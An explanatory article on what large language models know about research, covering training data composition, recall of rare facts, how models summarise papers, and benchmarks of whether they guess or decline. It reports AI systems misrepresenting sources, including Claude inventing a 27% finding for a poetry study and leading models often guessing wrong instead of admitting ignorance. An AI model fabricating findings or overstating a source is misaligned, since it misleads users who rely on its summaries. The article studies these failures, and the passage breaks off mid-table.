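# What AI models know best and least, and how far to rely on their summaries of research

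## How a model comes to know research, and three ways it summarises it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Assistants such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on these models, and people ask them to explain scientific papers and summarise research findings. The assistant may use what the model learned in training, a document the user has supplied, or documents it has looked up. Each method is prone to different mistakes, but the resulting summaries can look the same.

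In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise *Rhyme and reason*, an article Illingworth and Jack published in *Climate Risk Management* in 2018. Claude answered that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative. Members of two community groups in England wrote poems about environmental change in workshops, and the evidence is the poems and the two researchers' interpretation of them. Nobody took a memory test, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. Claude also gave the year as 2019.

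We can't tell from Illingworth's account whether Claude had the text of the paper, so it's hard to say what kind of mistake this was. If Illingworth attached the article, Claude misreported a document it had been given. If Illingworth typed only the title, Claude was writing from memory, or perhaps from a web search that turned up the wrong thing. The wrong year is weak evidence that Claude didn't have the text, because 2018 appears several times on the article's first page and Claude could have copied it from there.

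### Pretraining, step by step

What a model can write from memory depends on pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage of building it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In doing so, the model learns the structure of the language and a wide range of facts about the world.

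Most developers don't disclose what their training text consists of. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents for 41 releases of models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public. For 37 of them, the developers described the size of the data in enough detail to meet the audit's standard. Only three releases gave the data's make-up by domain, and all three came from projects that also publish their data and code. None of the 27 releases that offered little beyond the weights gave it. The audit does not cover closed models such as Claude. So anyone who wants figures has to take them from an open project and assume that commercial training data are broadly similar, which may be wrong in places. For instance, a company that had bought a publisher's archive would have a rather different mix.

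One of the best documented open projects is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how the developers made their training text. They started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult content, pages too short or too long, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies and repeated passages reduced it to 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original number.

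The developers then put some repetition back on purpose. They sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics, used a small classifier to score each page for quality, and repeated the best pages more often than the rest. In the example in *Olmo 3*, the worst 40% of pages are removed and the best 5% appear seven times.

(Deleting duplicates removes copies of a document. It does not remove restatements of a fact. If a thousand people have each written in their own words that smoking causes lung cancer, all thousand pages can stay.)

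During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, the penalty is $-\log p$. A confident correct prediction with *p* = 0.9 has a penalty of about 0.1, while *p* = 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty on that text, then moves on to the next stretch. Olmo 3 was trained this way on nearly six trillion tokens.

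Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by researchers at Google, explain what follows for rare facts. On average, the push that a fact gives to the weights is proportional to how often the fact turns up in the text:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \mathcal{L}] \propto p(f)$$

Here $p(f)$ is the frequency of the fact *f*, and the left-hand side is the expected adjustment that it causes. A fact stated on thousands of pages adjusts the weights in the same direction thousands of times. A fact on a single page adjusts them once, or a few times if the page is repeated, and the adjustments for all the other text can then overwrite the effect. The many facts and papers that appear this rarely make up the long tail.

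In their survey, Badhe and colleagues give another reason why a model tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with something plausible. The penalty favours likely text, which isn't always true. For a rare fact, the model can often do better on average by predicting the typical continuation than by trying to guess the right one. If a person was born in eighteenth-century France, for example, "peasant" is a good guess at their occupation, but if they were a clockmaker, the model will have written a false statement as fluently as a true one. Later stages of training can teach a model to decline obscure questions instead, though the researchers also report that this can suppress rare details the model does know.

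Something like this may explain the 27%. Abstracts often report percentage gains, and there is plenty of writing on how rhyme helps people remember things, but very little on what the clients of two English charities wrote about floods. If Claude had only the title to go on, it was drawing on far more text that fit the common pattern than text that fit the truth. This is a guess about one answer, and the account gives no way to check it.

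### What the training text has plenty of, and what it lacks

*Olmo 3* gives the following mix for the main stage of pretraining.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 409 | 6.89% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 152 | 2.56% |
| arXiv papers with their typesetting source | 50.8 | 0.86% |
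| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 | 0.04% |

Web pages include news reports, blogs, press releases and forum discussions, so a model's knowledge of a famous study probably comes more from what people wrote about it than from the study itself. Wikipedia has more influence than its tiny share of the data suggests, for two reasons. Other websites repeat its contents, and in a shorter second stage of training the Olmo developers included 3 billion tokens (3% of that stage) of questions and answers that another model had written from Wikipedia passages.

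Academic text makes up about one token in seven. The developers' crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after filtering. The crawler did not bypass paywalls, so it could collect a paywalled paper only if somebody had also posted a free copy.

Abstracts are much easier to get than full text. *S2ORC* (2019) introduced a collection of 81.1 million papers for text research, with abstracts for 73.4 million of them and open-access full text, extracted from PDFs, for 8.1 million. Open access has grown since then, but licences still make abstracts more available than full papers. arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, puts all its abstracts in the public domain but lets each author choose the licence for the full text. *Towards Best Practices for Open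 Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) puts the share of arXiv papers with a sufficiently open licence at about 15%. Kandpal and colleagues built a collection from openly licensed text only, and it contains 2,538,935 arXiv abstracts and 321,336 full arXiv papers, a ratio of roughly eight to one. The Olmo developers did not limit themselves to openly licensed text, and commercial developers may not either, so the ratio in their data is probably less extreme.

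Even abstracts are often missing. PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, held 40.5 million records in May 2026, and 28.7 million of them had an abstract, according to *A PubMed-Scale Dataset of Structured Biomedical Abstracts* (2026). For the other 29%, the index has little more than a title.

Far more papers are available as abstracts than in full, but the full papers contain more text in total because each is so much longer. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, estimated that the text available for training science models up to the end of 2025 included 74.2 billion tokens of full papers, 9.4 billion of abstracts, and 1,640 billion of educational web pages (with some pages counted more than once). So a model may have seen a great deal of full scientific text and still have seen any particular paper only as an abstract.

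Tables are scarce in training data. The Olmo filters removed any PDF that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. These are sensible rules for keeping out junk, but they can easily exclude a supplementary file of trial results too. Research in languages other than English is also scarce. Olmo 3's developers dropped it deliberately, and even in *Common Corpus* (2025), a multilingual collection, nearly 85% of the open science documents are in English. Results that nobody wrote up, often because an experiment found nothing, are in no collection.

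Training data also contains little recent work. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines the knowledge cutoff as the date when the collection of training data stopped. Developers usually quote a single date, but the Olmo report shows that the cutoff can vary by source. Its web pages and academic PDFs run to December 2024, the mathematical web pages to September 2024, the typeset arXiv papers to April 2023 and Wikipedia to March 2023. A model trained on this data could know of a 2024 study from a news report or a PDF without having seen an encyclopedia article about it.

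The amount of text also falls before the cutoff. Gebhart and Funk estimate that papers published in 2021 contributed 8.0 billion tokens of full text and papers published in 2025 only 6.5 billion, although abstracts grew from 1.0 to 1.2 billion. This is probably because free full texts take time to appear and to reach the collection, though a change in what the collection covers would produce the same pattern. A paper published a month before the cutoff has also had little time to gather the citations, reviews and arguments that would have repeated its findings. Badhe and colleagues report that, for anything after the cutoff, models often give outdated information or fail to reflect that things have changed.

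None of these shortages explains the problem with the poetry paper very well. The paper is free to read, under a licence that even the strictest open collections accept, and it had been online for eight years. If Claude was writing from memory, the problem was probably just that few people had written about the paper.

### From memory, from a supplied text, from search

A summary from memory is one the model writes without any source text to read. The typical error is to invent a paper, or to give a real paper a finding, sample size or year that it never had. The summary may also be out of date with no sign that it is. If the user asks for references, the summary is still from memory, because the model produces the references from memory too. Illingworth recommends asking an assistant to quote the exact sentence behind each claim, but warns that it can also invent that sentence, and is more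 likely to when it can't search the web.

When a model summarises a text that the user has pasted in or attached, it can copy the facts from the document, so it should be much less likely to invent them. It can still distort the text by leaving out a condition, turning a correlation into a cause, or stating a result more broadly than the study supports. This last error, called overgeneralisation, is common. Illingworth reports that distortion is now the usual problem, while made-up references have "pretty much stopped". The summary cites a real source but goes beyond what it says, or presents a limitation that the researchers raised about their own work as a key finding. This is one person's experience, but it is what one would expect as assistants work more from documents and less from memory.

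A summary from search adds a step that the user doesn't see. The system writes its own queries, picks some of the results, and reads all or part of them before writing the summary. It can miss the most important paper, or choose a press release over the trial it describes. If the full text is behind a paywall, the system may have only the abstract. It can distort what it reads, just as it can distort a text the user supplies, and it can also attribute a claim to the wrong source. If the search doesn't find enough, the model may fill the gaps from memory, so a summary with a dozen genuine links can still contain an invented sentence.

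These errors differ in how hard they are to catch. A reader can spot an invented finding by opening the paper, but has to read the relevant passage carefully to notice a distortion. A missing paper is hardest to detect, because every source on the list may be real and correctly reported. Only a separate search or a reader who knows the field will reveal the omission.

### What the reader of the paper has

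Even the poetry study's own abstract leaves out a lot. It describes the workshops as "a powerful way" to bring out how much neglected communities understand about environmental change and what they think of it, but gives no number of participants and no limitations. A model that had seen only the abstract could repeat that claim accurately but would have no basis for qualifying it.

Someone who reads the article learns how Illingworth and Jack reached their conclusions. They worked with St Luke's in Manchester, a charity for people with mental health needs, and Borderlands in Bristol, which supports refugees and people seeking asylum. Each group had three weekly sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Fifteen members of the St Luke's group wrote at least one poem, eleven people came from Borderlands, and a few environmental scientists took part at both. Illingworth and Jack analysed five poems that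 both of them had chosen, four of them from St Luke's. Jack had picked the poems that conveyed the most emotion, and Illingworth the ones that best showed how people made sense of environmental change.

Because the five poems were selected partly for their emotional force, they might well give a gloomier picture than the rest of the workbooks would. Illingworth and Jack acknowledge the small numbers and call them a strength because the aim was depth, though a reader may disagree. They also state that they were not trying to show any change in behaviour, and that they may have misread what the poets meant, a risk they tried to reduce by discussing the poems with them. The paper includes all five poems in full, so readers can judge the interpretations for themselves, as they could use the tables to judge the conclusions of a clinical trial.

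A paper can also contain details that nobody would think to ask about. At one session in Manchester, Illingworth brought a map showing that air pollution around St Luke's was low. Many participants strongly disagreed, and two of the five poems came out of that argument. Another poem mentions a flood on 18 July 1964, which neither researcher had heard of before reading the poem. These details could be more useful than the main conclusion to a council planning how to talk to residents about flooding or air quality, but a model asked for the paper's key findings would probably leave them out.

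Illingworth estimates that opening a source to check a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it maybe ten. That is enough to get rid of the 27%, but probably not enough to reach the flood or the argument over the map, which are several pages further in.

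## How well models recall common and rare facts

If each appearance of a fact in the training text makes a model slightly more likely to learn it, models should recall common facts better than rare ones. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured how much better, using models from 2022. It ends with a forecast about rare facts that has since been tested on later models.

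### Counting the documents behind a fact

The researchers took short-answer trivia questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. One question was in what city the poet Dante was born. To estimate how much of a model's training data covered the subject, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A plain word search would confuse people and places that share a name, so they used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. Running it on 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

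The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues checked one document by hand for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained the answer, 27% had some relevant information, and 40% were no use.

Even so, accuracy rose clearly with the number of relevant documents. The largest version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, or weights, answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this version was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM, which has 560 million parameters.

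Perhaps questions about rare facts are just harder. But people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the wording of the questions is probably not to blame. (An open-book test can't show whether a fact is hard to remember.)

Retraining a model gave better evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of filtered web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had in C4 (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), picked 100 from each group, deleted all of those questions' relevant documents, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had only a few.

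The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training, which made it slightly worse overall. But less training doesn't easily explain why the losses were concentrated on the common facts. The experiment is good evidence that the model's knowledge comes from the documents. It's weaker evidence about how many documents a model needs, because the researchers removed all the documents for each question at once.

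The forecast came from comparing BLOOM models of different sizes on questions from Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents. Each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy, and a straight line fitted the results very well ($R^2 = 0.98$). Extending that line to human accuracy implied a model with more than $10^{18}$ (a quintillion) parameters. In their introduction, Kandpal and colleagues give a smaller figure, a quadrillion ($10^{15}$), for "competitive" accuracy on rare facts, and they don't explain the difference. A quadrillion is about 5,700 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, and a quintillion is about 5.7 million times. The largest model used to fit the line was only about 300 times the size of the smallest, so either figure is a very long extrapolation.

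The researchers didn't expect more training text to solve the problem either. The five collections they examined largely agreed on which facts are common and which are rare, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so collecting a few billion more web pages would mostly add text about facts that are already common. Supplying the right text worked much better. GPT-Neo, another open family of models, no longer had trouble with rare facts when the researchers gave it the relevant Wikipedia paragraph.

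### Facts that a model has stored but can't produce

When a model gets a question wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it. Document counts can't distinguish these cases. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to try to do so. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten questions about each, and put the questions to 13 models, from the tiny Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking (intermediate text written for itself before answering) and eight times without, for a total of about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also marked the answers, and GPT-5 gave the same mark for 98.2% of a sample of 4,160.

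One of their examples is that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose an article names the band first and then the club. A direct question follows that order and asks where Oasis played its first gig. A reverse question asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

Each fact in WikiProfile has two direct questions and two reverse questions. In each pair, one question is worded much like Wikipedia and the other is in everyday language. All four also have multiple-choice versions. In the remaining two tasks, the model gets the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear, then either continues the sentence or answers a question about what comes next.

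The score on a question *q* is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Here $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals don't count either way. Calderon and colleagues then define encoding and knowing a fact *f* as follows:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

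$\mathcal{E}_f$ contains the two tasks that supply the article's text, and $Q_f$ contains the four direct and reverse questions. If a model completes the sentence about Oasis with "the Boardwalk" five times out of eight, it encodes the fact. If it also answers the direct questions but can't name the band that started at the Boardwalk, it doesn't know the fact in this sense. The researchers always measure encoding with the model's thinking turned off, because a model that thinks might infer the answer from other facts it has stored.

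These definitions sort facts into five profiles. The table gives the share of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models in the study and for the largest Gemma 3, a much smaller open model.

| Profile | What the model does | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encodes the fact and knows it without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
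| Recall failure | Encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encodes nor knows the fact | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts and GPT-5 about a third, despite having encoded them.

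Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions on about 35% of the facts it encoded, or 17% counting only the direct questions. That is still a lot of facts to miss when the model can produce them if shown the start of the article.

Leading models recall rare facts less reliably than common ones, even when they have encoded both. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare and 84.6% of the popular, a difference of 21 points. In other leading models, the difference in recall was often more than 25 points.

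The researchers also argue that making a model bigger improves what it stores more than what it can recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures drop from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, and the bigger models have stored far more. The share of encoded facts that the models recall directly rises with each of the four sizes, from 6% to 24%, 37% and 47%. This suggests that size helps recall too, at least in this range.

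### Reverse questions and thinking

GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did better on the direct questions. Earlier researchers called this pattern the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't get from B back to A. Their usual explanation was that the model had learned the link in only one direction.

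Calderon and colleagues disagree, because models no longer do worse on the reverse questions when they can choose from four options. In this format, nine of the 13 models did better on them, and the other four did about equally well on both kinds. The researchers argue that a model that can pick Oasis from a list must have some link from the club to the band, so the problem is recall.

I-don't-know-the-answer strategies could account for part of this, though.

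A model that can't recall the answer may still be able to rule out wrong options. One reverse question asks which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. One of the four options is Friends Again, which a model could eliminate from the wording of the question alone.

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but didn't directly know. It helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions shrank from nine points to two.

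It isn't obvious why thinking helps, since saying where a band first played doesn't take several steps of reasoning. A model that can't recall the answer at first might write that Oasis came from Manchester and started out in the city's clubs, and that text might help it recall the Boardwalk. It might also be making an educated guess, because the Boardwalk often put on new bands. Calderon and colleagues think that recall is the main explanation. Thinking made the answers more consistent, which random variation wouldn't do, and it led to correct answers for fewer than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. They accept that this evidence isn't conclusive, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

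Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that when a model invents facts while thinking, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. They could raise accuracy by favouring lines of thought that contained no invented facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The researchers concluded that models don't do their best thinking on recall questions by default. Further training improved that thinking.

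### What is left of the 2022 forecast

For facts like those in WikiProfile, the forecast looks much too pessimistic. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro knew nearly 80% of the facts from the least viewed pages, and it had to get all four questions right each time. Google doesn't publish the model's size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated the size of GPT-5 at about 2 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Even the top of that range is more than 150 times smaller than a quadrillion. (Li infers a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, so this isn't independent evidence.)

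The studies are only loosely comparable because they define rarity differently. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents, while Calderon and colleagues used page views, and a Wikipedia page with few readers may still have many copies in the training data. Their results do not show that models now know nearly everything.

The trend behind the forecast has held up better than the number. Li tested 201 models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among the 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. Li found no measurable advantage for newer models over older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small new models regularly match much larger old ones.

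At the hardest level, the best models answered 22% to 28% of the questions correctly, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses. The scores are low partly because Li assigned questions to this level when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of six reference models, got them wrong. But the questions ask for ordinary facts. Half ask for things like the year an institution was founded. The other half name a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably answer the second kind for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

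Li's test doesn't separate encoding from recall, but the effect of thinking gives a clue. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points. The results ranged from a loss of 11 points, probably because the model refused more questions, to a gain of 17. The benefit was greatest at the middle difficulty levels and disappeared at the hardest. If thinking mostly helps models recall what they have stored, many of the hardest facts were probably never stored. On this reading, Calderon and colleagues are right about Wikipedia, and Kandpal and colleagues are still right about rarer facts.

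### From Wikipedia facts to research findings

Most research findings are more obscure than the facts on little-read Wikipedia pages, since the results of an ordinary paper may appear nowhere except in the paper. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages because they wanted facts that even small models were likely to have stored. Wikipedia also has an outsized influence on training. They warn that their findings may not apply to other sources. Models probably haven't encoded anything close to 95% of published findings, though none of these studies measures that.

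A finding is also harder to get right than the name of a club, because it has a direction, a size, a group of people or things it applies to, and usually some conditions. A model could recall most of these and still give a misleading summary.

The reversal effect probably carries over to research papers. A paper gives its title and authors before its results, so "What did Illingworth and Jack find?" is a direct question, while "Who found that poetry workshops bring out what people think about climate change?" is a reverse one. Someone looking for a source to support a claim is asking the reverse question, which a model working from memory will probably answer less well.

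Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, come closer to testing research knowledge. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 open models, they fitted this curve:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex index, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The curve explains about 60% of the variation. Larger models do better, and 37 of the 38 models do better on topics with more literature, although for a few the relationship is close to zero.

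The largest model of known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. The formula gives about 33 trillion with rounded coefficients, which is close enough for such a rough fit. The 50 trillion estimate is a twentieth of the smaller figure from 2022, but still about 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Like the 2022 figure, it is an extrapolation.

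These scores measure recall of references, so they are only an indirect guide to how well models recall research findings. A model can reproduce a paper's title and authors perfectly without getting its results right. It could also have learned a famous result from news reports and be unable to name the paper.

### When sources disagree

All these tests assume that each question has one right answer. Research sources often disagree, and a good summary has to mention the conflict. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models remember more than one account of the same fact.

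The questions came from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. One model grouped the pages by subject and looked for pairs that gave incompatible accounts of the same thing. Another wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 of these conflicts. After a search for independent sources on both sides and a check by human reviewers, 1,094 questions remained. Many are different wordings of the same problem, so they cover only 402 separate disagreements.

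The researchers asked 32 models the questions without letting them search. They told each model to give all the values it could recall if reputable sources differed. An answer counted as complete if it contained every verified account, partial if it contained some, and failed if it contained none or added a wrong one.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
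| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models almost always recalled at least one account but gave both only about half the time. Larger models did better. Thinking helped some models a lot (GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14 points in complete answers), while the two smallest Qwen3.5 models did very slightly worse with it. For 206 of the questions, none of the 32 models gave a complete answer.

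The low failure rates don't mean that these models know obscure facts, because "rare" describes the web pages that Pan and colleagues started from, and several questions are about very famous people. A partial answer can also be a good one. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which the two accounts give as 26 and 27 August 1910. Models that gave both dates typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th. A model that gave only the 26th would have been right but would have got only partial credit.

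Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a public training collection supported each account. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common account went with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete answers. More support for the dominant account mainly went with fewer failures and more partial answers. These results show only a correlation, and the counts come from one collection, which may differ from what any of these models trained on. Still, if the same pattern holds for research literature, a model would be likely to recall a widely reported study and leave out a failed replication that few people wrote about.

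Averaged over all the models, answers were also more often complete when accounts differed because of how people had measured or estimated something (39% of questions) than when sources simply reported different things (18%). For example, 30 of the 32 models gave both 50 million and 100 million as estimates of deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic, but none gave both 1975 and 1978 as the year Mary Leakey discovered the Laetoli footprints. Historians discuss the range of flu estimates openly, so one document will often contain both numbers. A model would more often have to combine the two footprint dates from separate sources.

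## Which subjects models know, and whether they admit ignorance

A model that can't recall a fact can either decline to answer or make something up. The recall tests described so far reveal little about which it does. WikiProfile, for example, leaves refusals out of its scores.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, that measures both knowledge and willingness to decline to answer. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The company chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages. The questions therefore cover facts that people need at work, whereas earlier tests relied on trivia.

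### How the test works

An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications. One of them asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. (The answer is 24.8.)

The same system then revised or dropped unclear questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a detail of the source rather than knowledge of the subject.

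The system also tested the questions on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. So a model that scores 60% on it would probably do much better on the questions people usually ask, and Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their comparisons to easier or harder sets.

The models have no search tool and no documents, so every answer comes from memory. They are instructed to give just the answer, or to say they don't know it, because admitting that is better than getting it wrong. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model states that it doesn't know, the answer counts as not attempted, even if it mentions the right name as a possibility.

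### Accuracy, guess rate and index

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores from them:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{guess rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. The index runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining doesn't change the score.

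Suppose two models have the same accuracy, each answering 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a guess rate of 59%, so it gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400 questions and its index is (600 − 236)/10 = 36.4. The second has a guess rate of 4%, so it gives 16 wrong answers and its index is 58.4.

A model's guess rate is different from the share of its answers that are wrong. The first model has a guess rate of 59%, but of its 836 answers that were either right or wrong, 236 (28%) were wrong. For the second model, the share is 16 out of 616, or 2.6%. This share matters most to someone who reads only the answers and can't tell which are wrong. Artificial Analysis doesn't include it among its three scores, but readers can calculate it from the accuracy and the guess rate.

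A low guess rate isn't always a good sign either. A model that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero. Its index would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. Every model tested then attempted at least 42% of the questions. But in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guess rate on the leaderboard, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly everything.

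### A year of results

When the test came out in November 2025, only three models had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8. Its accuracy was 36%, slightly below the 39% of Grok 4 and of GPT-5 at its high setting, but its guess rate was lower. GPT-5 had a guess rate of 81%, which by the formulas gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had an accuracy of only 16%, but its guess rate was just 26%, so its index was higher than GPT-5's, at about −6.

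Scores then rose quickly. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mostly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with an index of 44, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

In October 2026 the company replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. It also says that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new set.

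| Date and version | Best index | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, original | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5 high) |
| September 2026, original | 44 (GPT-6 Astra high) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1 max) |
| End of October 2026, version 1.1 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon high) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1 max) |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on both this version and the old one, which allows a rough comparison. Its accuracy was 67% on the old version and 68% on the new, and its index rose from 43 to 46. So the new set is about as hard as the old one for a model at this level, and Gemini 4 Carbon's lead looks like a real improvement.

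### How often the newest models guess

Most leading models still guess a lot. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, with the November results in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the version 1.1 leaderboard. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much thinking a model does before it answers. Numbers marked "≈" are calculated from the published scores using the formulas, so they may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

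| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Guess rate | Index | Wrong share of right-or-wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 48% | 4% | 46 | ≈4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 58% | 11% | 54 | ≈7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | ≈65% | 50% | 48 | ≈21% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | | 55% | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | | 59% | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | max | 68% | ≈69% | 46 | ≈24% |

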